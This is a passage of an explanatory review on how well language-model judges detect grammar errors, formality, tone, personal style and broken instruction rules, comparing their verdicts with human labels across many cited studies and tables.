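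Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, measured this on 4,384 English sentences, mostly by learners, that experts had already corrected. The experts had changed as little as possible. A model's change counts as right only if it matches theirs, so a harmless synonym counts as a mistake. The researchers first told the models to return each sentence with "all grammatical and spelling errors fixed". They then tried a stricter prompt, "Make MINIMAL, PRECISE edits to fix errors", which also banned paraphrasing and changes of style. A third version added eight corrected examples. For every 100 corrections that the experts made, Claude Opus 4.6 did the following (the counts follow from its precision and recall):

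| Prompt | Expert corrections made | Other changes | Expert corrections missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix all errors | 51 | 38 | 49 |
| Minimal edits | 31 | 13 | 69 |
| Minimal edits, with examples | 41 | 21 | 59 |

With the plain prompt, the model made 38 changes that the experts had not made, which is the overcorrection that researchers complain about. But it also missed 49 of the experts' 100 corrections and made fewer changes in total than they did. A model that is poor at telling faulty wording from correct wording will both overcorrect and miss errors. The stricter prompt cut the unwanted changes by about two thirds, but the misses rose from 49 to 69. The examples recovered half of the corrections lost under the stricter prompt but added eight unwanted changes.

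An instruction can also have the opposite effect. Park, Do and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, told GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to "find as many errors as you can" and dropped a request to preserve the sentence structure. On an English test set, the model made 54.8% of the experts' corrections, up from 51.7%, but 48.2% of its changes were right, down from 52.8%. This effect is much smaller than the one for Claude Opus 4.6.

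Careful prompting can improve a model's overall score as well as shift the balance between missed errors and unnecessary changes. Karpo and Chernodub also put several sentences in each request, which reduced unnecessary changes, and had a model revise the prompt based on the mistakes. With both methods, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.3 out of 100 on a separate test set, measured by a version of F1 that gives precision more weight. The best single model trained specially for the task had scored 78.7. So when a developer tries one prompt and finds the judge too strict or too lenient, the result reflects the prompt as much as the model.

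### Models asked to mark errors

When a model is asked to mark faulty words, its instructions affect how many it marks. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six models, all now superseded, with people on three tasks: marking errors in translations, propaganda techniques in news articles, and errors in short summaries of data such as weather forecasts and phone specifications. Most of the errors in the summaries were factual, but the categories also included repetition and unnatural phrasing.

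The researchers tried several prompts on 84 of the summaries. With the full guidelines that people had received, Llama 3.3 marked an average of 2.4 passages per summary. Without the detailed guidelines, it marked 3.4. With the guidelines and a request to reason step by step, it marked only 0.8, because it dropped errors whenever it could find an argument against them. Removing the detailed guidelines and adding the reasoning request each made its marks agree less with the researchers' own. DeepSeek-R1, which always reasons before answering, varied less, marking 1.0 with the detailed guidelines and 1.6 without them.

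The models often marked things that were not errors, such as rounded numbers and stray formatting, and people did much the same. The researchers checked 216 of the models' marks without knowing which model had made them, and judged 49.5% correct. They judged 45.3% correct in a sample of 108 marks by paid workers who had all passed a qualifying test. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since half of the models' marks came from the propaganda task and all of the workers' came from the summaries. Also, only one researcher checked each mark. Still, the workers' marks were clearly not a reliable standard for scoring the models. Even the models' correct marks overlapped only 24% with people's marks, or 51% ignoring the type of error assigned. A low agreement score in a marking task can thus mean that the model and the person each found real errors that the other missed.

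The wording of the task clearly helps explain why models seem lenient in one study and overzealous in another. Changing the prompt more than halved the number of changes Claude Opus 4.6 made, and changed the number of Llama's marks fourfold. The form of the task matters too, because a model asked to correct a sentence can raise a false alarm at every word, while a model asked a yes-or-no question about it can raise only one. The choice of sentences also plays a part, because the linguists behind M-GATE wrote errors that are easy to overlook, while learners make plenty of obvious ones. But wording can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged far more sentences than the average model given the same question. None of these studies directly tested the effect of the task by giving the same models the same sentences as both a yes-or-no question and a correction task.

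### Letting a model check the test

Kasner and colleagues paid about $500 for people to mark 1,000 data summaries, and o3-mini did the same for $3.60. But using a model to check the test sentences to save money can remove the cases on which models fail.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied tests made of minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one meant to be acceptable and the other not. Native speakers sometimes disagree with a pair's author about which sentence is acceptable, so researchers normally have people check the pairs to find such cases. The study used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12. At least half of the people rejected the author's label on 5.5% of the English pairs and 6.6% of the French ones.

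Three recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, chose the more natural sentence in each pair. On the English pairs, they agreed with most people 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more than a panel of five people (93%). But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose labels people rejected, while one person caught 47%. A checker that accepted every label would also agree with most people about 94% of the time, just as the judge that never flagged flattery was 90% accurate.

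The single person also raised many false alarms, since the others rejected only 16% of the pairs that person flagged. On the English pairs, the best model check had an F1 score of 0.25, compared with 0.24 for one person and 0.33 for a panel of three. The English pairs had only 19 bad labels, so these gaps could be due to chance. The models did better on the French pairs, where they caught 38% to 46% of the bad labels and one person caught 50%.

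Tang and Qu also tested the same models on the same pairs with a different question, which provides the cleanest evidence here on how the form of a question matters. Each model rated the two sentences in a pair separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers flagged the pair if the supposedly good sentence did not get the higher rating. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 39% of the bad English labels this way, up from 9%, but its agreement with people fell from 95% to 90%. Across the three models and both languages, this method also flagged 5% to 23% of the pairs that at least three quarters of people had supported.

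A researcher who deletes every flagged pair loses those good ones, which tend to be harder for models than the good pairs that remain. The study tested ten small open models and counted a pair as right if the model gave the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Among pairs that most people supported, the models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on those that Gemini's ratings flagged than on the rest. Deleting all the flagged pairs raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random did not change it. One French pair contrasts "copinages" with the English borrowing "plugs". People preferred "copinages" 92% of the time, but six of the study's seven model checks flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models got it right.

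Some of this would happen with human checkers too, because pairs that people disagree about also tend to be hard for models. Models scored 13.7 points lower on pairs that a single person flagged than on the rest, and 21.7 points lower on pairs that a majority of three flagged. In Dutch, where the researchers fixed the whole procedure in advance, the gap for Gemini's flags was 13.4 points, and deleting the flagged pairs raised accuracy by only 1.6 points more than deleting random pairs. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed under any filter, so filtering mainly distorts absolute scores. The ten models had at most 9 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large for today's strongest models.

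### From grammar to tone

A developer can build a similar test for flattery. A writer could take the chatbot's advice about the job letter and produce one version with no compliment, one with a brief, deserved compliment, and one with gushing praise. The set needs compliant replies that look like violations, such as warm praise for an excellent letter. Without them, a judge that flags every compliment would look perfect. The developer should also test the judge with the exact prompt it will have in practice, since a new prompt can change both the misses and the false alarms. If a model helps screen the test replies, people should check the ones it flags before anyone deletes them, as Tang and Qu recommend for sentence pairs.

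Burkert and colleagues suggest that models accept some grammar errors because native speakers often make them, so the errors are common in the text the models learned from. A model judging tone may accept stock compliments and office jargon for the same reason, since these are also common in that text. This is a guess, as none of these studies tested tone.

The labels are much harder to transfer. Grammar rules determine whether a Finnish suffix is wrong, but a compliment in a reply is flattery only if readers take it that way. The writer's intention can't replace readers' judgments, and experts who mark poor style may disagree with each other. M-GATE also gave models single sentences, while tone depends on the whole reply and the message it answers. Kasner and colleagues consider marking passages a poor way to rate a text's overall style.

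A model's grammar score does not predict its score on vaguer rules, which could be higher or lower. Gross flattery is probably easier to spot than a wrong Finnish suffix, but a faintly patronising remark may be harder to judge than any of the sentences the linguists wrote.

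## Recognising formality, tone and personal style

Formality is vaguer than grammar but easier to define than flattery, and researchers have labelled a great deal of text for it. Much of this work comes from research on style transfer, the rewriting of a text in another style while keeping its meaning. Researchers need to check whether each rewrite has the new style. For years they trained small models to do this, and more recently they have asked large language models instead.

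### How a sentence gets its style label

One way to get labels is to have people rewrite sentences. GYAFC, the standard benchmark for formality, pairs informal sentences from Yahoo Answers with more formal rewrites by people, and labels every rewrite "formal", however formal it is. "idk its weird" might become "I do not know. It is strange", which is more formal than the original but would still be out of place in a contract. *Casual as an Anchor* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people rated the formality of GYAFC's rewrites on a scale from −3 to 3, the average was only 0.38. The label therefore means "more formal than the original", which is not what a developer means by a rule such as "write formally".

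Another way to label formality is to have people rate each sentence and average their ratings. A second well-known collection, the Pavlick dataset, has such ratings for sentences from news, emails, blogs and online answers. The ratings show how formal each sentence is, but researchers who use them often leave out sentences with middling ratings. Personal style doesn't require ratings, because the author's name can serve as a text's label.

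### Trained classifiers and prompted judges

A trained classifier usually starts as a small general-purpose language model. Researchers feed it labelled sentences, compare its predictions with the labels, and adjust it until the two mostly match. It then gives any new sentence a probability of being formal. It takes little compute to run, but it isn't given a written rule, so its standard of formality comes from the labels. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, point out that each new style also needs its own training data, and that a classifier of this kind doesn't measure how far the style has shifted. A prompted judge needs no training data, and a developer can change its standard by editing a sentence in its prompt.

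Yu and colleagues compared two trained classifiers with GPT-4o, which they gave a written definition of formality. The test used sentences from the Pavlick dataset:

| | Formal sentences right | Informal sentences right | All sentences right |
|---|---|---|---|
| English classifier | 95.2% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| Multilingual classifier | 100% | 0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o with a definition | 100% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

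The multilingual classifier labelled every sentence formal, probably more because it was a poor fit for this text than because trained classifiers are limited in general. The English classifier is a fairer comparison for GPT-4o, which had an error rate of 2.0% against the classifier's 8.8%.

But the test included only sentences with an average rating above 2.5 or below −2.5, so nearly everyone who rated them must have found them extremely formal or extremely informal. Most chatbot replies fall between those extremes, as do most of GYAFC's rewrites. Among the rewrites, a trained classifier accepted 91.1% of about 100,000 "formal" sentences as formal, but GPT-4o accepted only 9.8% of a sample of 1,000.

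The two methods applied different standards, so neither number is an error rate. The classifier was trained on traditional formality datasets. GPT-4o's prompt defined formal text by its hedging phrases, passive constructions and nouns made from verbs, as in the study's example, "It appears that an unexpected event occurred, the nature of which remains unclear." By that standard, "Blue is my favorite color" is not formal, and the study's three human annotators agreed that GYAFC often mixes casual sentences with formal ones. The 91.1% may also mean very little, because the study cites the same source for that classifier as for the multilingual one that labelled everything formal, and the two may be the same classifier.

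*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) used almost the opposite standard. Its prompt told the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to count any standard, grammatical English as formal, even if it was conversational or in the first person, and to count only slang, emoji, swearing and the like as informal. "Blue is my favorite color" would pass as formal. Both prompts are reasonable, but a chatbot that wrote ordinary correct prose would fail nearly every check under one and pass nearly every check under the other. If a developer writes only "be formal", the judge could apply either standard.

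The definition of formality also matters when researchers use the same one to train a model and to score it. Yu and colleagues built a dataset in which each sentence has an informal, a casual and a formal version. GPT-4o drafted the versions using their definition, and people revised them. They then trained a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to turn informal sentences into formal ones. Its F1 was 0.88 after training on the new dataset and 0.06 after training on GYAFC. GPT-4o also judged the results, using the same definition. The gain shows that the small model learned the definition, but it is weaker evidence that readers would find its sentences formal. Character training can have the same problem when a model is scored by the rules it was trained to follow.

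### Where judges and people part ways

Zhou and colleagues checked their judge on 100 texts from four experimental language models. Two of the researchers read each text and marked whether they agreed with the judge's verdict, then settled their differences by discussion. They accepted 89% of the verdicts on formality overall, including 99% of the "formal" verdicts but only 55% of the "informal" ones.

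If the judge labelled every text either formal or informal, these figures imply that it called about 77 formal and 23 informal. People rejected about one of the 77 formal labels and ten of the 23 informal ones. If a developer had used the judge to enforce "write formally", it would have missed almost no violations, but nearly half of its flags would have been wrong. It called texts informal too readily, even though its prompt set a high bar for doing so.

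The two researchers gave the same mark on 87% of the texts before their discussion, with a kappa of 0.31, so they were not very consistent with each other either. People who see a verdict before giving their own tend to go along with it, which would raise the agreement. But the researchers picked texts to cover every level of fluency, including gibberish, which would make agreement less likely because it is hard to say whether a broken, repetitive text is informal. With only about 23 "informal" verdicts, the 55% could easily be off by 20 points.

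The study also used a trained classifier for formality. Across 4,560 combinations of model, method and setting, the classifier's average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the share of the judge's verdicts that favoured the target style. The classifier and the judge therefore largely agreed about which settings produced more formal text, but the judge's verdicts on single texts were much less reliable, and the two may share a bias.

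Agreement also varies by language. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, changed the internal activity of a Google model, Gemma 2, to make its writing more or less formal, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results from 0 to 1. To check the scores, a fluent speaker of each language rated 30 of the texts, which were completions of openings such as "In my opinion, the movie was". For two of the languages the study also reports the correlation between human raters:

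| Language | Judge and a human rater | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.80 | not reported |
| English | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Hebrew | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.37 | not reported |

In English, the judge did almost as well as a second person. In Hebrew, it did noticeably worse. Russian had no second rater, so it is unclear whether the judge was poor or the texts were hard to rate. Kialy and colleagues describe the results as within the range of human disagreement, citing published correlations between people of about 0.5 to 0.7. That is fair for English and German, but the Hebrew and Russian figures fall below the range. The estimates are also imprecise because they rest on only thirty texts. The true Russian correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.64, and the English one from 0.56 to 0.88.

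Poor Hebrew probably doesn't fully explain the Hebrew result, because the same model did very well on a narrower question in that language. The researchers collected sentences containing words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" in "there was a big fire in London" and "that movie was straight fire", and asked GPT-4o-mini which meaning each sentence used. On 100 Hebrew sentences, half of them slang, it found 98% of the slang uses, and 92% of its slang verdicts were right. On 50 English sentences, it found every slang use and mistook one literal use for slang. Deciding whether one word is slang is a much more definite task than placing a whole text on a scale, and people would presumably agree about it more often. A developer who wants to keep slang out will probably get more reliable verdicts from a rule against slang than from a rule in favour of formality.

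The judge's scores also depend on how the request is worded. Rephrasing it, for example by asking about "register" instead of "formality", gave scores that correlated at 0.77 with the original ones. The judge's scores agreed about as well with an English speaker's.

### Politeness, appropriateness and the pull of fluency

Many rules of tone, unlike formality, leave no traces in spelling or vocabulary. Pauli and colleagues tested a prompted judge, Llama 3 70B, on a wider range of styles. The judge saw a sentence, a rewritten version and the intended style, and scored from 1 to 5 how well the style had changed. The table shows how these scores correlated with people's style ratings. Where people also rated fluency, the last column shows how closely those ratings tracked their style ratings.

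| Aim of the rewriting | Number of texts | Judge's style score and people's | People's fluency rating and style rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| More appropriate arguments | 1,350 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 2,928 | 0.46 | not rated |
| Formal or informal | 640 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Simpler (rewritten by systems) | 135 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Simpler (rewritten by people) | 65 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
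| Six styles, new test set | 500 | 0.63 | not rated |

The judge did worst on appropriateness, where the task was to rewrite an unsuitable argument to make it suitable for a discussion. Of the styles in the table, appropriateness is probably the closest to "do not be condescending", since both depend on how a reader would feel about being addressed that way. The comparison is only suggestive, because none of these datasets covers condescension or empathy directly.

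In every row with a figure in the last column, people's fluency ratings predicted their style ratings better than the judge's style scores did. A judge that ignored style and scored only fluency could therefore have matched or beaten these correlations. The comparison puts Llama at a slight disadvantage, because the same people rated both fluency and style, and someone who is generous about one may be generous about both. Even so, a correlation of 0.57 on formality is poor evidence that a judge recognises formality. A better test would include clumsy sentences in the right style and fluent ones in the wrong style.

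The new test set shows how much the choice of texts can matter. For the part on politeness, GPT-4o-mini wrote rude email-style sentences, then a very polite version of each and another that was only slightly more polite than the original and contained a factual mistake. Other parts do the same for persuasive requests, catchy headlines and formal English, and the researchers wrote two more parts by hand. On older datasets, BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, matched people's ratings of whether the content had been preserved slightly better than the judge did (an average correlation of 0.69 against 0.64). On the new texts, BERTScore's correlation fell to 0.11 and the judge's rose to 0.82. BERTScore had done well on the older datasets because they contained few rewrites that changed the style a lot but kept the meaning, or that changed the meaning but kept much of the style.

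On the same 500 texts, the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's was 0.82 for content and 0.63 for style. The correlation for style may be lower partly because nearly all the rewrites succeeded in changing the style, so the ratings varied little and were harder to predict. People agreed strongly with each other about content (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the study gives no figure for style, so it is unclear how much higher than 0.63 a judge could have scored.

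Pauli and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't ask a model for a verdict. They gave a small Llama model the original sentence with an instruction to rewrite it in the target style, and measured how probable each word of the actual rewrite was. They then measured the same probabilities after instructions to paraphrase or simply repeat the sentence. The style score for a rewrite of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) is

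$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i^{\text{style}}-\max\left(p_i^{\text{paraphrase}},\,p_i^{\text{repeat}}\right)\right)$$

If the target is politeness, the style instruction should make a word like "kindly" more probable and so raise the score, while words carried over from the original should add little. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method scored higher than the much larger judge on appropriateness (0.32 against 0.25) and sentiment (0.57 against 0.46). It scored only 0.19 on formality and was useless on simplification by systems (0.02), so it is an interesting check on a judge but can't replace one.

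### Telling apart two texts from the same model

Developers often want to know which of two versions of a chatbot is closer to a style they have chosen. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives judges a similar task. The judge reads a text by one writer, then picks which of two other texts is closer to it in style. The 636 cases came from eight sources, including short stories, song lyrics, news reports, work emails and Reddit posts.

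The researchers ran the task in three forms. In the easiest, one candidate was by the same writer and the other came from a different source, so a judge might have to choose between a lyric and a scientific abstract. In the next, both candidates came from the same source but had different authors. In the hardest, a language model wrote both candidates in answer to the same request, but was given a sample of the writer's work for only one of them. The table gives the share of correct choices, and guessing would give 50%.

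| Method | Different sources | Different authors | Same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.1% | 80.7% | 67.8% |
| o4-mini | 91.7% | 75.0% | 59.7% |
| StyleDistance | 92.6% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| BLEU | 86.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 26.3% | 41.8% |

StyleDistance is a small model trained to place texts in a similar style close together, and BLEU only counts the words and phrases that two texts share. GPT-4.1 clearly beat both on the two easier forms of the task. On the hardest, its lead over BLEU was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.18). Llama's scores are below 50% because the prompt also let it answer "both" or "none", which counted as wrong. When the researchers allowed only two answers, it scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

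Combining methods helped little. The best combination, a weighted vote of GPT-4.1, StyleDistance and two word-counting measures, reached 69.3% on texts from the same model. That is not reliably better than GPT-4.1 alone. On the Reddit posts, the combination got 30 out of 56 (53.6%). The reference posts averaged only 38 words, which leaves little style to match. Many rules for chatbots apply to replies of about that length.

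The same-model form is the closest of the three to comparing two versions of one chatbot. Both versions answer the same requests, so a judge can't tell them apart by subject. They also share most of their training and therefore many of their habits. The difference that matters may be a slightly warmer phrase or one fewer compliment. Eye-tracking researchers saw a similar drop when they held the subject fixed and compared only the wording of simplified paragraphs.

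The 67.8% probably understates GPT-4.1's ability, though. The answer counted as correct was always the text that the model wrote after seeing the writer's work, even if it had failed to imitate the writer. The researchers found that it often missed features such as trailing dots, unusual capital letters and niche slang, and in those cases there may have been no right answer. People do not find style easy to judge either. In a small separate exercise, human annotators agreed with each other 64% of the time on style, compared with 78% on content.

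A judge that is right about two pairs in three can still be useful for comparing versions. Over 1,000 requests, the version closer to the target would win about 680 times, which is far more than chance would produce. This works only if the judge's mistakes don't consistently favour one version. If the judge tends to pick longer replies, for example, and one version writes longer replies, a larger sample will make the wrong answer look more certain.

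### High agreement on a friendlier test

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result. It studies "vibe-testing", the habit of trying a model on one's own tasks and judging it by feel. Of the 51 mostly technical people surveyed, 82% had done this. The researchers automated the process for programming questions. They described a user, such as a beginner or an experienced developer, to a judge and asked which of two answers that user would prefer on qualities including clarity and tone. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

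Six graduate students then made the same kind of comparison. On questions in their original wording, the judges agreed with the students 89% of the time (kappa 0.78). The students agreed with each other 94% of the time (kappa 0.80). By both measures the judges were nearly as good as another person, which is much better than most of the results for formality.

The test was small, with 32 comparisons, 24 of which used the original questions. It was also fairly easy, because the researchers left out long answers to spare the students and kept only pairs on which at least two judges had agreed. The judges agreed only 78% of the time overall, with a kappa of 0.39, so this filter removed many of the doubtful cases. Agreement was lower on the other eight comparisons, whose questions had been rewritten to suit a particular user, and the researchers treat that result as inconclusive. The figures also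 measure overall preference between two pieces of programming help, and someone may prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with its tone.

The high agreement may be partly because comparing two replies is easier than judging one, but the size of the difference between the replies looks more important. Comparison alone can't explain it, because Jangra and colleagues also asked for comparisons, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 96% to 68% as the candidates became more alike. The students compared GPT-5.1 with the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Pro with Gemma 3 4B, a far smaller model. Models so far apart often differ in length, layout and manner at once. No one has yet given the same judge the same replies both singly and in pairs while controlling the size of the difference, so the two explanations can't yet be fully separated.

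The study also shows that a verdict depends heavily on which user the judge is judging for. On one set of programming problems in their original wording, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o in 9% of comparisons when the judges judged for a beginner and in 88% when they judged for an advanced developer. A terse answer that suits an expert may strike a beginner as brusque. Even expert readers often disagree about tone. As with plain language, a developer has to tell both the judge and the people who check its verdicts who the intended reader is.

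A model judge that reliably distinguishes a company's chatbot from a rival's may do little better than chance at distinguishing last month's version from this month's. To measure its accuracy on those two versions, people need to judge pairs of their replies, including pairs on which the model judges disagree.

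## Checking one instruction at a time against human labels

A developer may need to know whether a particular reply breaks a particular rule, not just which of two chatbots sounds better. To test judges on this, researchers split an instruction into separate rules, have people label each rule as obeyed or broken in each reply, and count how often the judge's labels match. Suppose a user writes, "My bread didn't rise. Tell me why in under 80 words, in a friendly tone, and don't lecture me." Of the four rules in that instruction, a short program can check only the word limit. If a reply explains the problem briefly and cheerfully but ends by telling the user to read recipes more carefully next time, people would probably mark three rules as obeyed and one as broken. A judge that marks all four as obeyed would match three of those labels but miss the only violation.

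### How people labelled the rules

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of this kind, with 842 instructions and 6,011 replies. The instructions average about five rules each, which makes roughly 32,000 verdicts. The instructions come from 14 existing test sets, real requests to a chat service, and a language model that made simple requests harder. Some are single requests, some end a longer conversation, and others include a system prompt, which is a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot. For most instructions, a model drafted the list of rules and people corrected it. Sixteen models wrote the replies, but all the replies to any one instruction came from the same model, so that they would differ less in general writing quality.

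Scripts checked some of the hard rules. For the rest, the researchers trained 22 annotators, mostly graduates and students. Two of them independently judged each reply, and another person settled every disagreement and checked about a third of the verdicts they agreed on. Under the guidelines, any omission or error meant "Not Followed".

Before their disagreements were settled, the two annotators gave the same verdict 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. This kappa is a better guide to how far people agree independently than the 0.87 Wen and colleagues report from a later round of checks. They call the later result almost perfect agreement, but the annotators in that round could see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them.

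The finished set also has fewer unclear cases than ordinary use. The researchers removed instructions with ambiguous rules and kept a reply only if people agreed that it was clearly better or worse than another reply to the same instruction. This selection seems to have raised the share of broken rules. The first round's agreement figures imply that annotators marked about 14% of rules as broken, compared with 25% in the finished set.

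### How well judges find broken rules

The table shows results for eight of the 14 judge models that gave verdicts rule by rule. The last column gives Kendall's tau for the verdicts' ranking of the replies to each instruction.

| | F1 on broken rules | F1 on obeyed rules | Ranking of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.744 | 0.923 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.681 | 0.909 | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.660 | 0.901 | 0.572 |
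| GPT-5 mini | 0.628 | 0.897 | 0.519 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.610 | 0.887 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.531 | 0.880 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.496 | 0.882 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.335 | 0.845 | 0.238 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.151 | 0.801 | 0.094 |

The row for people comes from a new group of annotators who followed the same procedure, including having a third person settle disagreements. They reproduced the original labels on broken rules with an F1 of only 0.744. A judge could hardly be expected to do much better, so Gemini 3 Pro's 0.681 is a respectable result. GPT-5.1's 0.610 is about what a judge would score if it caught 61 of every 100 violations and raised 39 false alarms. F1 doesn't show whether a judge's errors were mostly misses or false alarms.

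The F1 scores on obeyed rules are high, but a judge that passed everything would score about 0.85, slightly more than Llama 3.3 70B did. On broken rules, a judge that flagged everything would score about 0.41, and half of the 14 models scored lower. Both baselines are approximate because the study averages its scores over instructions.

Wen and colleagues also sorted the rules into seven categories and calculated the Matthews correlation for each. The judges did relatively well on numbers and format. They struggled and fell furthest behind people on style, which includes genre, emotion, tone and narrative perspective, and on situation, which includes role-playing as someone such as Churchill near the end of the Second World War.

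That gap is the study's most useful result for anyone writing soft rules, because it suggests that vagueness alone doesn't explain the judges' trouble with style. Vague rules should also make it hard for a new group of people to reproduce the labels, yet people did clearly better than the judges. Some of the gap may come from shared conventions, since the annotators took the same tutorial and may have learned ways of handling borderline cases that nobody explained to the judges. A developer could close that part of the gap by putting worked examples in the prompt. Wen and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no verdicts may suit these rules badly and that finer grades would help. The style category also includes rules such as "use a first-person perspective", which are much easier to check than "don't lecture me", so the gap could be wider for tone alone.

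The judges also ranked replies less accurately when stronger models had written them. Wen and colleagues think this is because stronger models write better replies that differ less from one another. A developer near the end of character training faces the same problem, because the obvious failures are gone and the judge has to find the occasional sentence that is slightly too smooth. A judge that did well on an early version of the chatbot may therefore do worse on the final one.

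### A judge that always says yes

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judge models on 653 rules from 141 instructions. People labelled each rule "yes" if the reply clearly obeyed it (555 rules), "partial" if the reply obeyed it only in part (33), and "no" if the reply clearly broke it (65). Three people independently labelled the rules for a tenth of the instructions and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88.

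With labels this lopsided, a judge that answered "yes" every time would be right on 555 of 653 rules, or 85.0%. Its F1 for "yes" would be

$$\frac{2\times555}{2\times555+98}=0.92$$

where 98 is the number of rules it wrongly passed. Its F1 for each of the other two labels would be 0, so its macro-F1 would be 0.92 divided by three, or 0.31. The table compares this imaginary judge with the real ones. Lee and colleagues ran four of the models both with and without their reasoning mode, which makes 11 settings in all. The last column shows how often a verdict changed at least once when the same judge answered the same question five times.

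| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 85.8% | 0.60 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85.5% | 0.52 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 85.3% | 0.53 | 24.2% |
| *Always "yes"* | *85.0%* | *0.31* | *0%* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 84.8% | 0.60 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 83.6% | 0.57 | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 82.8% | 0.64 | 5.2% |
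| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% | 0.59 | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1% | 0.61 | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 80.9% | 0.62 | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.5% | 0.59 | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.44 | 35.4% |

Always answering "yes" is more accurate than eight of the 11 settings but has a lower macro-F1 than all of them. The judges find some violations but also raise false alarms. GPT-5.2 without reasoning made about 147 errors. Only 98 rules had a label other than "yes", so at least 49 of its errors were on rules that people said the reply obeyed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning has the best macro-F1, yet it is less accurate than always answering "yes". A published accuracy of 85% for a judge of this kind is therefore hard to interpret unless the share of violations is known.

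Macro-F1 gives the 33 "partial" cases the same weight as the 555 "yes" cases, so a few verdicts on the rarest label can change a judge's rank. The gaps between the leading judges are too small to show which is best.

This test is weak evidence about how well models judge tone, though it is good evidence about how well they judge instructions in general. Only 51 of the 653 rules concern style, and Lee and colleagues give no separate accuracy for them. The style category covers tone, voice and persona, including rules such as "polite" and "beginner-friendly", so it is close to what a developer of a chatbot's character cares about. But if people found violations of the style rules as often as of the other rules, the whole set would contain about eight style violations, counting partial ones, which is too few to estimate a detection rate even if someone published the verdicts.

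The replies may also have been fairly easy to judge. A small model, Qwen3 4B, wrote all of them, because stronger models would have broken too few rules to make a useful test. If Wen and colleagues are right that stronger models' replies are harder to judge, the same judges would be less accurate on replies from a leading chatbot.

### When a reply half obeys

All the judges had trouble with the label "partial". When people said that a reply obeyed a rule only in part, most of the judges answered "yes" more often than "partial". Their prompt did not encourage this leniency, since it told them to be strict and to use "partial" only when there was clear evidence for it. But the finding rests on 33 cases of all kinds, few of which can have concerned style.

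Partial compliance matters a good deal for soft rules, because they are usually broken only in part. A chatbot told to use plain language is more likely to write five plain sentences and one that tells the user to "leverage" something than a whole reply in jargon. That reply breaks the rule under Wen and colleagues' guidelines. Lee and colleagues would call it "partial", and many judges would pass it. A developer who wants such replies to fail has to say so in the judge's prompt, and should include examples of half-kept rules among the human labels used to check the judge.

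The pass mark can hide the same problem. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts from 1 to 10 on rules such as keeping to a given tone, and counted half marks or better as a pass. By this measure, all seven models tested kept to the given tone at least 99% of the time. A program that checked the same models' texts against a readability target passed only 42% to 81% of them.

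The tone check gives every model 99%, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Holding a tone may be that easy for a model writing a short advertisement, but the judge may also have missed failures. On 250 replies covering all the rules it judged, GPT-4o-mini agreed less with two experts (0.82 and 0.83) than the experts did with each other (0.94). Purpura and colleagues do not break these figures down by rule, so the judge's agreement with the experts on tone is unknown.

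### Violations written on purpose

The best detection rates come from *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well chatbots keep following instructions over long conversations. The researchers checked four candidate judges before relying on one. They took 500 rules and 500 tasks and had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash write one reply to each task that obeyed the rule and another that broke it.

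| Judge | Violations caught | Compliant replies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 98.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 98.8% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | 98.4% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98.1% | 84.9% |

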